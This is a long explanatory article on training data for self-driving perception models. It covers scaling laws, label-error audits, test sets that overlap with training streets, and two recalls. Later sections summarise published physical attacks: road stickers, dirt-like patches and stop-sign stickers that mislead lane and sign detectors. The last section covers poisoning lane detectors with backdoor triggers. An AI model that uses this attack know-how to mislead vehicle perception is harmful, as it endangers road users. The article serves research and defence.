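By 2025 researchers at large companies were measuring driving data in thousands of hours. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on recordings from the chipmaker NVIDIA that covered more than 400,000 kilometres in over 10 countries. An end-to-end model turns camera images into a driving path with few or no separately labelled steps. Nobody had to outline a curb, because the correct answer for each image was the path the human driver took over the next three seconds.

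The researchers doubled the training set nine times, from 16 to 8,192 hours, and kept the training and test recordings in separate geographical areas. They then measured how far the predicted position was from the real one after three seconds. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced this distance from 93.6 to 91.2 centimetres. The curve they fitted was

relative error = 1.358 · h^(−0.396) + 0.543

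where h is the number of hours and the error at 16 hours is about 1. At 8,192 hours the formula gives 0.581, which is already close to the floor of 0.543. Even unlimited driving data would therefore reduce the error by only about another 7 percent. Naumann and colleagues estimated that a 1 percent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, a 3 percent improvement 29,000 and a 5 percent improvement 273,000.

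The floor is partly due to the model's small size. A version with a larger image network needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's result at 8,192. The forecasts also underestimated how much data was needed. A curve fitted to results from up to 2,048 hours predicted that the model would need 4,793 hours to reach its final accuracy, a little over half of what it actually needed.

The forecast for turns was even worse, at 2,789 hours. Turns made up only 5.2 percent of the data, and with the full set the model's error was 173 centimetres on turns, compared with 88 for lane keeping. Since a car usually has to turn to enter a driveway, an average dominated by lane keeping is a poor measure of how well the model would enter one.

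Better predictions did not always produce better driving. Naumann and colleagues also tested their models in a simulator, on two highway routes with little traffic, and measured the distance driven between departures from the drivable area. That distance increased with training data up to 256 hours, then stayed at around 1 kilometre. They attribute this partly to a lack of examples showing how to recover. Once a simulated car drifts off course, its camera captures views that are rare in recordings of competent human driving. Pomerleau had expected the same problem with ALVINN.

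Researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo reported more encouraging results in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). They trained 84 models to predict how cars, cyclists and pedestrians would move, on data from 447,000 hours of manual driving. They estimated that the best use of a tenfold increase in computing was to make the model about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. They then adapted the best models to drive in a simulator. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as the computing used in training increased.

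Waymo's result is compatible with NVIDIA's plateau because the experiments differed. Waymo's researchers increased model size and data together, and they gave their models a list of road lines, traffic lights and road users that other software had already recognised, rather than camera images. The result therefore supports using large amounts of data for planning, but it does not show how many images the perception model needs to find the road lines.

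Other recent driving models also had diminishing returns from more data. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports a path error of 1.016 metres with 100,000 video segments, 0.880 metres with 500,000 and 0.874 metres with 2 million. The last fourfold increase reduced the error by less than 1 percent. However, the number of training steps stayed the same, so training used each of the 2 million segments only a quarter as often as each of the 500,000. Longer training might have produced a larger gain.

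Models that generate driving video may learn more from each hour of footage than perception models do. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) describes more than 200 training runs in which repeated footage worked about as well as new footage. The paper suggests this is because this kind of training adds fresh random noise to the video on every pass. A perception model does not get the same benefit, because a curb's label is the same on every pass.

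### What the millions count

Driving datasets with similar totals can contain very different data. *X-Foresight* (2026) describes 280,000 hours of driving from seven cameras, cut into 34 million clips. This comes to about 28 billion images at the 4 frames a second used in training. Waymo's 541 million examples contain no images, and they overlap because the researchers took a new one every 1.5 seconds from 30-second segments.

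| Work | Amount quoted | Camera images | Source of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmood and colleagues, BDD100K segmentation | 7,000 images | 7,000 | pixel labels |
| Sun and colleagues | 300 million images | 300 million | software, with about 20% wrong |
| Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 hours | about 295 million per camera | the path the driver took |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 541 million examples | none | recorded movements of road users |
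| *X-Foresight* | 34 million clips | about 28 billion | the recordings themselves |

None of the four largest collections relied on people to outline objects by hand. They are evidence that developers benefit from millions of images or many hours of driving, but not that developers need millions of hand-labelled images.

### Where a few thousand images are enough

TuSimple's 3,626 training images were enough for a score of almost 97 percent on its own highway test. *LaneNet* (2018) describes another lane detector built with just over 5,000 labelled images of highways and city roads. Its developers improved its performance on difficult images by adding about 1,000 images labelled only with the number of lane lines. Small datasets can work for highway lanes because the lanes look much the same from one kilometre to the next. Developers also often start with a model already trained on a million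 or more general photographs, then train it further on the few thousand lane images.

A score of 97 percent is less impressive in a moving car, because a system that processes 10 images a second handles 36,000 an hour, and if 3 percent of them went wrong, that would be more than 1,000 errors an hour. The planner can ignore many brief errors, but not a shadow that the model labels as a lane line for several seconds. If the exponent b is 0.3, cutting the error to a tenth would take about 2,150 times as many images, or 7.8 million for a dataset that started at TuSimple's size. Nobody has established that lane detection follows this exponent, so the figure is only a rough guide.

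A highway lane detector does not need millions of images to reach an error of a few percent on familiar roads. A model may need that many if its error has to be ten times lower, or if it must recognise rare driveways in many countries, but this estimate assumes that developers choose images at random.

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, argue that random collection is wasteful because many images add almost nothing to what a model has learned. They used a pretrained model to group similar ImageNet photographs and treated those far from the centre of their group as harder. A model trained without the easiest 20 percent was about as accurate as one trained on the full set. This ranking needed no labels, so a developer could use it before paying annotators.

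Their mathematical analysis suggests that much larger gains are possible. With a perfect measure of which examples are useful, a few well-chosen ones could reduce the error from 3 to 2 percent, which might otherwise take ten times as much randomly chosen data. The benefit shrinks quickly when the measure is imperfect. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score each example individually are generally unsuitable for keeping 30 percent of the data or less, and therefore cannot beat the power law. On present evidence, selection can trim a large dataset, but it has not reduced millions of images to thousands for a task as varied as driving.

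Which images are best to keep also depends on how much data a developer has. Sorscher and colleagues found that keeping only hard examples helped when data was plentiful and hurt when it was scarce, because a model has to learn the ordinary cases first. A team with 2,000 curb images should keep its plain, well-lit curbs, while a carmaker with millions can discard many of them. Every selection method they tested also worsened existing imbalances between categories, so they had to protect the smaller ones. Without that protection, a method could remove most of the curb cuts from a street dataset along with repetitive images of road.

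Selection saves more on labelling than on collection. In the driveway example, a developer would still have to collect 10 million images to find about 100 entrances, but would pay annotators to check only 10,000.

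## Marks on the road that mislead a trained lane detector

A lane detector can make dangerous mistakes even if every label in its training data is correct. Someone without access to that data can place a mark on the road, and the detector may then report a nonexistent lane line or show a real one with a false bend. Such test-time attacks are possible because a model learns to use any pattern that helps it predict the labels, including patterns that people ignore.

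### Useful patterns that people ignore

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave this explanation an exact form. They define a feature as any calculation f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

This means the feature's sign tends to match the label. The feature is also robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the most harmful change allowed, which is usually too small for people to notice.

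Suppose a faint pixel texture scores 0.5 on average for lane paint (y = +1) and −0.5 for bare asphalt (y = −1). A model will learn to rely on the texture because it helps predict the label. But if an invisible change can shift the score by 1, an attacker can give asphalt the score of paint. The shape of a long white stripe is much harder to imitate without anyone noticing. Ordinary training does not favor the stripe over the texture, because the loss measures only how well the model predicts the labels.

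To test whether real photographs contain such fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each training photograph very slightly, so that an existing model put it in a randomly chosen category, and changed its label to match. To a person, the photographs looked unchanged and the labels looked wrong. They then trained a new model on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3 percent right, compared with 95.3 percent for a normally trained model and 10 percent for guessing. When they chose the new labels by a fixed rule instead, so that the visible shapes in each category always went with the same wrong label, the new model still scored 43.7 percent. It had learned from the faint alterations, and what it learned also applied to unaltered photographs.

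An attack designed for one model often works on another, partly because models trained separately on similar images are likely to learn some of the same fragile features.

Fragile features are probably not the only cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes attacks that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights rather than any feature of the data. The features may also be less alien to people than they seem. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people did better than chance at guessing which label a computer would give to a misleading image. Since Ilyas and colleagues worked with photographs of objects, their results suggest how a lane detector could go wrong but not how often it will.

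### Why resistance takes more images

A common defence is adversarial training. At each step, the training program looks for the small change to an image that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights using the altered image. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed that learning to resist such changes can require a much larger training set.

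They analysed an artificial problem with two classes, in which each example consists of d numbers scattered around its class average. They set the scatter so that a single labelled example was enough to classify new ones with an error of at most 1 percent. If an attacker may change every number by up to ε, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to

ε² · √d

No training method can do much better, because a smaller set does not contain enough information. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, while a camera image of 1280 by 720 pixels has 900 times as many. In this simplified problem, going from the smaller image to the larger would therefore multiply the data needed by about 30. Real images have far more structure, so the calculation shows only why large images might make the problem worse.

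A model that Schmidt and colleagues trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 classified about 87 percent of new photographs correctly, but only 47 percent when they attacked it, which was the best published accuracy under attack at the time. The model resisted attacks on almost all its training images but often failed to resist them on new ones. On a set of more than 600,000 images of house numbers, accuracy on ordinary images levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did.

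Handwritten digits were easier to defend because their pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding each pixel to one or the other removes small changes. The same rounding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, and it is unlikely to help with street images, which are full of greys.

The additional images do not all need labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into wrong answers on the original image and answers that change when the image changes. Only the first part requires labels to measure. The approach could suit companies with thousands of hours of unlabelled driving video, although Zhai and colleagues tested it only on digits and CIFAR-10.

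Adversarial training also commonly reduces accuracy on unaltered images, according to *Ignition Phase* (2025). Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in some simple problems more data can even widen the gap between adversarially trained and ordinary models. A carmaker might therefore have to accept slightly worse lane detection on every drive to protect against a rare attack.

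### Three stickers at an intersection

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (March 2019) reported that stickers on the road had caused a Tesla Model S to enter the oncoming lane.

Researchers first tried to hide a real lane line from a Tesla by blurring the markings, according to IFLScience. The car still recognised them, and the team concluded that unobtrusive marks were unlikely to disable lane recognition in a moving Tesla. Faking a line was easier, as three small stickers were enough to make Autopilot follow a lane that did not exist.

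Tesla's training data may explain both results. Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* says the company presumably trained the detector on many broken or partly hidden lines. This would help on worn roads, but it could also make the detector more likely to mistake a few scattered marks for a line.

The location made the attack easier. Sato and Chen point out in *WIP*, a 2022 progress report on the security of lane detectors, that the test took place at an intersection without lane lines. Lane-centring systems are generally not designed for such places, and there was no real paint that the system could have followed instead of the stickers.

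Tesla replied that the stickers were "not a real-world concern", because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the research "solid work", according to the South China Morning Post. The lab had separately taken control of the car's steering with a gamepad. Tesla told CyberScoop that it had fixed the "primary" flaw with security updates in 2017 and 2018, but it dismissed the findings that depended on altered surroundings as unrealistic.

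### A dirty patch on a marked road

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested whether an attack could succeed on a road with clear lane lines before a driver had time to react. They designed patches that looked like dirty road repairs and left the real lines visible. The dirt pattern made openpilot report lane lines that bent to one side.

A single wrong reading would have had almost no effect. Openpilot could change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second, or 1.25 degrees before the next camera image arrived. At 45 mph, that moves the car about 0.3 millimetres sideways. The patch therefore had to mislead the detector in one image after another, while the car's drift kept changing the camera's view. The researchers simulated this drift when they designed the pattern.

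The researchers used 40 short recordings of real drives, half on highways and half on local roads, and tried to steer the car left and right in each, giving 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the simulated car moved 73.5 centimetres off course on a highway, or 28.5 centimetres on a local road, within 2.5 seconds, which they took as the average driver's reaction time. The least conspicuous patches succeeded in 97.5 percent of scenarios, and two more visible versions succeeded in all of them. Successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average.

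A 12-metre patch worked in 66 percent of scenarios, while a straight white line painted over the same length worked in 2.5 percent. Keen Lab's stickers covered less than 5 metres, so they would probably have had little effect on openpilot where real lane lines were present.

Sato and colleagues also ran three tests beyond the recorded drives:

| Test | Patch | Vehicle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
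| Recorded drives | added by software | simulated | 97.5 to 100% success |
| Paper road at 1:12 scale | printed | none, camera on a tripod | steering command of 24.5° to the left |
| Driving simulator | added by software | simulated | hit a barrier or truck in every run |
| Dead-end road | none, false lane readings fed into openpilot | real Toyota Camry | hit cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 runs |

None of these tests combined a full-size patch with a moving car. The paper road test showed that a pattern could still work when printed and viewed through a camera under 12 levels of lighting. Without the patch, openpilot's steering command in the same position was 0.9 degrees to the right. In the Camry test, which showed what can happen when lane readings are false, the car's automatic emergency braking never activated, and its collision warning sounded in only five runs, on average 0.46 seconds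 before impact. The lane departure warning did not help because it used the same false readings.

The researchers also assumed that the attacker had recordings of the road and full knowledge of the driving software. Against other versions of openpilot's lane detector, the patches succeeded 63 percent of the time on average. The researchers could not test the closed systems of Tesla or General Motors.

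Sato and Chen simulated attacks on four lane detectors trained on the TuSimple highway images. A painted line pushed the car off course in the direction the attacker intended in 90 percent of scenarios with the most vulnerable detector and 30 percent with the most resistant. But between 5 and 30 percent of runs failed without any attack, partly because of errors in the simulation, so some of the apparent successes may not be due to the line.

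The most resistant detector was also the least accurate on TuSimple, at 88.6 percent compared with about 96 for the others. It fits a smooth curve to each lane line, and Sato and Chen note that this type of detector is biased towards straight lines because most lines in the training images are straight. That bias may have protected it on highways but could weaken it on bends. Unlike an invisible change to an image, a painted line is a cue that people use too, though a driver can often see that a new line contradicts the rest of the road.

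### Stop signs on production cars

Attacks that succeed on research models can fail on the cars people buy. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reproduced three published sticker attacks that hide stop signs or speed limit signs from a camera, and tested them on four recent cars from best-selling US brands. The researchers designed each attack on two public models because the carmakers' models are secret.

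This gave 30 combinations of attack, model, car and sign, and the researchers ran each three times. The attack never worked in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6 percent when the attacks were tried on unfamiliar models.

Wang and colleagues think one reason is that many cars store the signs they have detected. Three of the four still had a sign in memory 60 seconds after the researchers hid it, and they cleared it only after passing its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. A fake sign has to succeed only once. If an attack works with probability x at each of m independent moments, its overall chances are

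hiding a sign: x^m

faking a sign: 1 − (1 − x)^m

When x is 50 percent and there are five moments, hiding a stop sign succeeds 3 percent of the time and faking one succeeds 97 percent of the time. Wang said in an announcement from UC Irvine (2025) that this memory made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". The team's tests on production cars covered only hiding.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. Differences between the carmakers' models and the public ones probably also matter. The tests covered only sunny afternoons on a rooftop car park at 5 mph.

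These results do not carry over directly to lane keeping, because a sign stays in one place and keeps its meaning until the car has passed, while a lane-keeping system has to update the position of the lines continuously. The 2026 work on lane keeping by Zhang and colleagues, and by Yang and colleagues, gives no success rate for deliberate marks against production cars.

### What could absorb a wrong reading

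The steering limit keeps a single bad image from having much effect, and software that compares successive images can reject other brief errors. Neither is enough against a patch that stays in view and consistently bends the detected lane.

A second source of information could help more. A laser scanner can detect lane paint from differences in reflected light, so a pattern designed for a camera may not mislead it. A detailed map could show that the reported lane bends where the real one is straight. But the software has to allow for ordinary errors in detection and in the car's estimated position. A check that tolerates a difference of one metre would miss a line 60 centimetres out of place, while a much stricter one might raise frequent false alarms.

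Sato and colleagues wrote in 2020 that lane-centring systems in private cars generally used neither laser scanners nor such maps, mainly because of their cost. Robotaxis often have both, so the openpilot results are weak evidence about them. Sato and colleagues also tried five filters on the camera image, including blurring and compression. When a filter was mild enough to leave normal driving unaffected, the attack still succeeded at least 99 percent of the time.

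Tesla answered that the driver can take over if the car starts to drift. This is a better defence against a slow drift than against a patch that moves the car out of its lane in 0.9 seconds. An attentive driver might react to the patch before reaching it, but in a survey of 100 people by Sato and colleagues, fewer than a quarter said they would take over before the patch began to work, even for its most visible version. Drivers are also not always attentive, as the Mountain View crash showed.

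## Audits that found wrong labels and overlapping test sets

A perception model can learn errors even when no attacker has tampered with its training data. Audits of widely used datasets have found that annotators overlook objects or interpret the labelling rules differently, and that researchers sometimes test a model on the same streets they used to train it.

### Pedestrians without labels

Udacity, an online school, released a set of 15,000 driving images for students learning to build a self-driving car. In February 2020 Brad Dwyer, a founder of the computer vision company Roboflow, reported that a hand check had found problems in 4,986 of the images, or 33 percent (Roboflow, 2020). Thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists had no label. Some label boxes surrounded nothing, some appeared twice and others were far too large. Of the 4,986 images, 217 had no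 labels, although they showed vehicles, pedestrians or street lights.

A missing label does more harm than a missing image because training usually treats anything without a label as background. A model that correctly detects an unlabelled cyclist therefore gets a higher loss and becomes less likely to detect similar cyclists.

The 33 percent is the share of images with at least one wrong label, and the share of labels that are wrong may be much lower. If every image contained ten objects and the mistakes were independent, an error rate of 4 percent per object would leave at least one wrong label in about a third of the images (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34).

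Roboflow corrected the labels and re-released the dataset. Dwyer expected the original errors to make models worse, but had not yet trained models on both versions to measure the difference. VentureBeat reported that the annotation company Autti had labelled the images using both software and human work, though it is unclear whether this caused the errors.

Udacity replied that the dataset was purely for teaching and that the project had been inactive for three years, according to Sophos' *Self-driving car dataset missing labels for pedestrians, cyclists*. It also said it had never claimed the labels were complete. Dwyer had not examined other driving datasets, and considered this one particularly poor compared with those he knew from other fields. The audit is therefore weak evidence about the data carmakers use. It also reported problems with boxes around objects, not with curbs or lane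 markings.

### Wrong answers in the test set

Errors in a test set are harder to notice, because developers rely on the test set to show them where a model goes wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten popular collections of images, text and sound. Software flagged suspicious labels, and five online workers reviewed each flagged label, except in the two largest collections, where only a sample was reviewed. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

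On average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. The rate for ImageNet was 5.8 percent, or 2,916 of 50,000 photographs. The true rates could be higher, because people reviewed only the labels that the software had flagged.

Many of these photographs had no single correct label. Most workers preferred the label the software suggested for 1,428 of the 2,916. Most thought both labels fitted another 597, and that neither fitted 293. The workers reached no majority on the remaining 598. Annotators would probably have similar trouble with a partly lowered curb, where the boundary between "curb" and "curb cut" depends on a rule.

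None of the ten collections was a driving dataset, and no one seems to have done a comparable hand check of lane or curb labels in the large driving datasets. Evidence about those labels comes mainly from individual scenes that researchers noticed while studying something else.

### Scattered mistakes and consistent ones

The effect of wrong labels depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose annotators label a curb cut as "curb" with probability r, at random, and otherwise label it correctly. If the model gives such images a probability p of showing a curb cut and 1 − p of showing a curb, its average loss is

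−(1 − r) · ln p − r · ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = 1 − r. If annotators label 10 percent of curb cuts as "curb", the model learns to assign a probability of 90 percent to "curb cut" and 10 percent to "curb". The probability for "curb cut" is lower than it should be, but the model's top prediction is still correct.

Random labelling mistakes matter more when there are few examples. If each label has a 30 percent chance of being wrong and the dataset has five examples of an unusual driveway, there is a 16 percent chance that most of their labels are wrong. With 100 examples, the chance is close to zero. Collecting more images helps with random errors as long as the correct label remains the most common one.

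More training images do not correct systematic labelling errors. If annotators always label a curb cut as "curb", the training loss is lowest when the model gives "curb cut" a probability of zero. The model then predicts an unbroken curb across every driveway. If the test labels follow the same rule, this model scores 100% on curb cuts, while a model that recognised them correctly would score 0%.

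Because curb cuts are rare, an overall error rate for the labels would hardly reveal this kind of failure. (Someone who tampered with labels on purpose would also want the mistakes to follow a pattern.)

The same applies to positions. If annotators draw the foot of a curb sometimes two pixels too high and sometimes two pixels too low, the errors largely cancel out in training, but if they always draw it too high, the model learns the shift. For the camera in the first section, that two-pixel shift would place a curb 20 metres ahead about 90 centimetres too far away.

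Real labelling errors are often systematic. Northcutt and colleagues found that this was the main kind of error in the datasets they studied, where annotators tended to confuse particular pairs of classes. Larger models also learned these confusions more readily than smaller ones. On the mislabelled test images, they predicted the wrong label more often and the correct one less often.

Wrong test labels could lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Correcting the labels in the existing ImageNet test set did not change the models' ranking. But if the share of mislabelled images had been 6 percent higher, the small model ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. A carmaker that buys a bigger model to learn from inconsistent curb labels may partly be paying for a model that copies its annotators' mistakes more closely.

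### Tested on the training streets

A test can mislead developers even when all its labels are correct. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, studied online mapping, in which a model turns what the car's sensors currently detect into a small overhead map. The map usually covers 60 by 30 metres around the car and shows lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings.

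Most researchers trained and tested these models on nuScenes, which covers about 5 square kilometres of Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse 2, which covers about 17 square kilometres of six US cities. In both datasets, each drive is entirely in either the training set or the test set. This works fairly well for detecting cars, because the traffic on a street changes from one drive to the next. But curbs and lane lines stay where they are, so a second drive down the same street has nearly the same labels as the first.

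Lilja and colleagues measured how many test images were taken within 5 metres of a training image. They then re-split both datasets by area, keeping every city in both the training and test sets, and retrained several published models. The table shows the results for MapTRv2, one of the strongest models, using only cameras.

| Dataset | Test images within 5 m of a training image, original split | Same, geographic split | MapTRv2 score, original split | MapTRv2 score, geographic split |
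|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 85.5% | 1.1% | 72.7 | 26.2 |
| Argoverse 2 | 41.9% | 0.0% | 65.3 | 55.2 |

The score, called mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is lower when a model misses lines or predicts lines that don't exist. A predicted line counts as correct if its average distance from the labelled line is within a set limit, and the researchers averaged the results for limits of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres. Across all the models they retrained, scores fell by an average of more than 35 points on nuScenes and 12 on Argoverse 2.

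Validation scores on nuScenes fell more for lane dividers (from 61.8 to 20.9) than for road boundaries (from 63.7 to 32.6), according to figures reprinted in *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026).

The models probably scored lower because they had memorised streets. The lower scores alone do not prove this, because the new test areas could have been harder, but two other results support it. In one nuScenes scene, a model trained on the original split drew a road edge that was completely hidden in the images. The model used only the current images, so it could not have seen the edge a moment earlier.

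Lilja and colleagues also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many images from the same nuScenes drives. This raised its validation score by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by no more than 0.7 on the geographic split, so the extra images mostly helped the model memorize streets it had already seen. Adding about 20 percent more images from new places raised its test score on the geographic split by 2.5 points, from 26.2 to 28.7.

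The overlap also distorted decisions about model design. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as an extra task had raised its score from 56.6 to 59.8 on the original nuScenes split, but its score stayed at 48.8 on the geographic split of Argoverse 2.

Information tied to a particular place can make memorising easier. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) describes a model that also receives an aerial photograph of the street. If the same place appears in training and testing, the photograph is identical in both. For maps of 100 by 50 metres on the original nuScenes split, the model scored 90.1 inside the training area and 39.3 outside it. The score outside is based on only a few hundred images, so the size of this gap is uncertain. For maps of 60 by 30 metres, the model's score outside the training area was close to its score on the geographic split.

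### Roads that no camera could see

Poh and colleagues looked for the same problem in NAVSIM, a widely used test for end-to-end driving models. In NAVSIM's first version, 89.6 percent of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They made a new split by location and trained each model twice, once on the original split and once on the new one. They then compared the results on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set, although the original training set often included the same place from another drive.

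The three models with cameras or laser scanners scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100 when trained on the geographic split. A model without sensors, which could not recognise a place, lost only 1.5 points. DiffusionDrive had the largest loss. Its score fell by 6.9 points where a drive in the original training set had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and by 0.7 points elsewhere, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero, for example because its planned path left the road, rose from 5.4 to 10.6 percent.

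DiffusionDrive also predicts a map, and 65 percent of the mapped area was outside every camera's view. With the original training data, its average IoU for lane centre lines was 35.4 percent in the hidden part and 32.4 percent in the visible part. With the geographic split, the figure for the hidden part fell to 9.7 percent. Removing the map labels from training left the gap in driving scores at about 5.5 points, so the model had memorised places even without being trained to map them.

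Studies disagree on how much of a driving score comes from memory. Löwens and colleagues (2026) removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop in DrivoR's score on a test that partly used re-rendered views. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models on recorded scenes, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Their result is convincing for recorded scenes, but it doesn't show how much memory affects tests with re-rendered views.

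A robotaxi that serves the same district every day could benefit from having memorized its streets, until the road layout changes. But a private car has to work on streets that its developers never recorded, and a score from an overlapping test set is a poor measure of how well it will do there.

Overlap can also hide label errors. The training and test labels for a street come from the same map, so a lane divider missing from the map is missing from both. Lilja and colleagues show a nuScenes scene whose labels omit lane dividers visible in the images. A model trained on other streets detected these dividers, and the test counted the detections as mistakes.

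Poh and colleagues show similar scenes in NAVSIM, where the labels omit part of the drivable area. Models trained at those places omitted it too, while models trained elsewhere predicted it. Neither group of researchers counted how often this happens, so these scenes don't show how common the error is.

### Which tests have changed

Some researchers have adopted the geographic splits that Lilja and colleagues published. *SDTagNet* (2025) and *MapLightning* (2026) use them for both datasets, and *MapLightning* also reports that a rival split of nuScenes still has a 2.1 percent overlap. But *DAMap* (2025) gives results on the original splits, and *Polymap* (2025) states that most existing methods still used the original nuScenes split. A reader comparing two mapping scores therefore has to check which split each one uses.

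For detecting cars and other moving objects, *MapLightning* keeps the original split on the grounds that overlap matters less there. That is reasonable, but overlap may still affect the results somewhat. When Poh and colleagues retrained the SparseDrive model on a geographic split of nuScenes, its object detection score fell from 41.8 to 32.8, though the different test scenes could explain some of the drop.

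OpenLane-V2, which tests whether models can identify how lanes connect, now also has geographic splits. *Enhancing Lane Segment Perception and Topology Reasoning with Crowdsourcing Trajectory Priors* (2024) applied an existing split to it. Kalfaoglu, Ozturk and colleagues made a new one in *TopoMaskV3* (2026). The official test labels are not public, so they rebuilt the labels from the Argoverse 2 maps. Their own model scored highest on the new split, with 28.5 out of 100.

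Some newer datasets address overlap between training and test locations from the start. Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026), in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, released recordings from Karlsruhe, Frankfurt and Sindelfingen but withheld their maps of Stuttgart for future tests. The four mapping models they tried on the released cities scored between 7.6 and 9.9 on lane markings. These scores are not comparable with those on nuScenes, because the models had to distinguish nine classes of marking. *BhopalMLS* (2026), a paper on a laser dataset, reports that 35.0 percent of the test route lies within 5 metres of a training route.

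Comparing locations is a better way to find overlap between training and test sets of road images than comparing the pictures themselves. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes software that searches for similar images in the two sets. This can find near-copies, but it could miss two pictures of the same curb taken in different weather or from opposite directions.

### Two recalls

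In their filings for two US recalls involving road edges or lane lines, the companies did not list training data as a cause. On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. According to The Robot Report, it was going 8 mph, and yellow stripes on both sides marked the path for vehicles. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software and map in 672 vehicles.

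NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, lists the conditions that had to apply at once for such a collision. The pole had to stand within the road boundaries, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the drivable surface. The perception system had to give the pole a low damage score. The pole also had to be in the car's intended path, with no other objects nearby that the car would avoid.

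The missing road edge was therefore part of the problem, and Waymo added such edges to its map and changed the software. Like a set of labels, this kind of map records where the road ends, but the car uses it while driving. The filing gives no reason for the low damage score, which could have come from training data or a hand-written rule. ABC 17 News' *Waymo recalls driverless cars* adds that the problem arose in places without a curb or clear shoulder.

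Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled the software in 332 vehicles in December 2025 because the vehicles had crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. On August 26, one of its robotaxis had made a wide right turn and stopped partly in the opposing lane. By December 5, the company had found 62 such crossings, none of which led to a collision.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), Zoox blamed "mislabeled double parked vehicles", unexpected route changes and poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. "Mislabeled" could mean either that labels in the training data were wrong or that the software misclassified parked vehicles on the road. Zoox did not specify which, and it did not report any failure to detect lane lines.

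## Training images that plant a hidden fault in a lane detector

An attacker may poison training data to make a model worse in general, to make it fail in chosen cases, or to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a fault that stays hidden until a particular object or pattern, called the trigger, appears in the camera image. Researchers have planted backdoors in several kinds of lane detector by altering a small part of the training images, in one experiment only 20 out of 3,626.

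### Spoiling a whole model or one part of it

An attacker could make a curb detector worse overall by changing labels at random. This takes a lot of changes, because a model can tolerate many scattered mistakes. It is also easy to notice, since the model's score on a correctly labelled test set drops.

Making the model fail in chosen cases takes fewer changes to the training data. For example, relabelling every curb cut as "curb" would have the same effect as the systematic labelling errors in the previous section. A developer who tests the model on correctly labelled curb cuts will still find this fault, because it appears in ordinary pictures of them.

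A model with a backdoor handles curb cuts and lane lines correctly until the trigger comes into view. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) distinguishes two ways of planting a backdoor. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and replaces their labels with false ones. In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes only the images and leaves the labels correct.

### Why a backdoored model passes ordinary tests

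Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, describe BadNets (Gu and colleagues, 2017) as the first backdoor attack on deep learning. Its trigger was a small patch added to some of the training images.

Such a model passes ordinary tests because of what training rewards. The loss on a poisoned training set has two parts:

total loss = loss on ordinary images + loss on images with the trigger

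A model that learned only to find lanes would have a low loss on images without the patch and a high loss on images with it. A model that finds lanes correctly but gives the false answer whenever the patch is present has a low loss on both. It can learn both behaviours because the patch distinguishes the two groups of images. An ordinary test set contains no patches, so it measures only the first behaviour.

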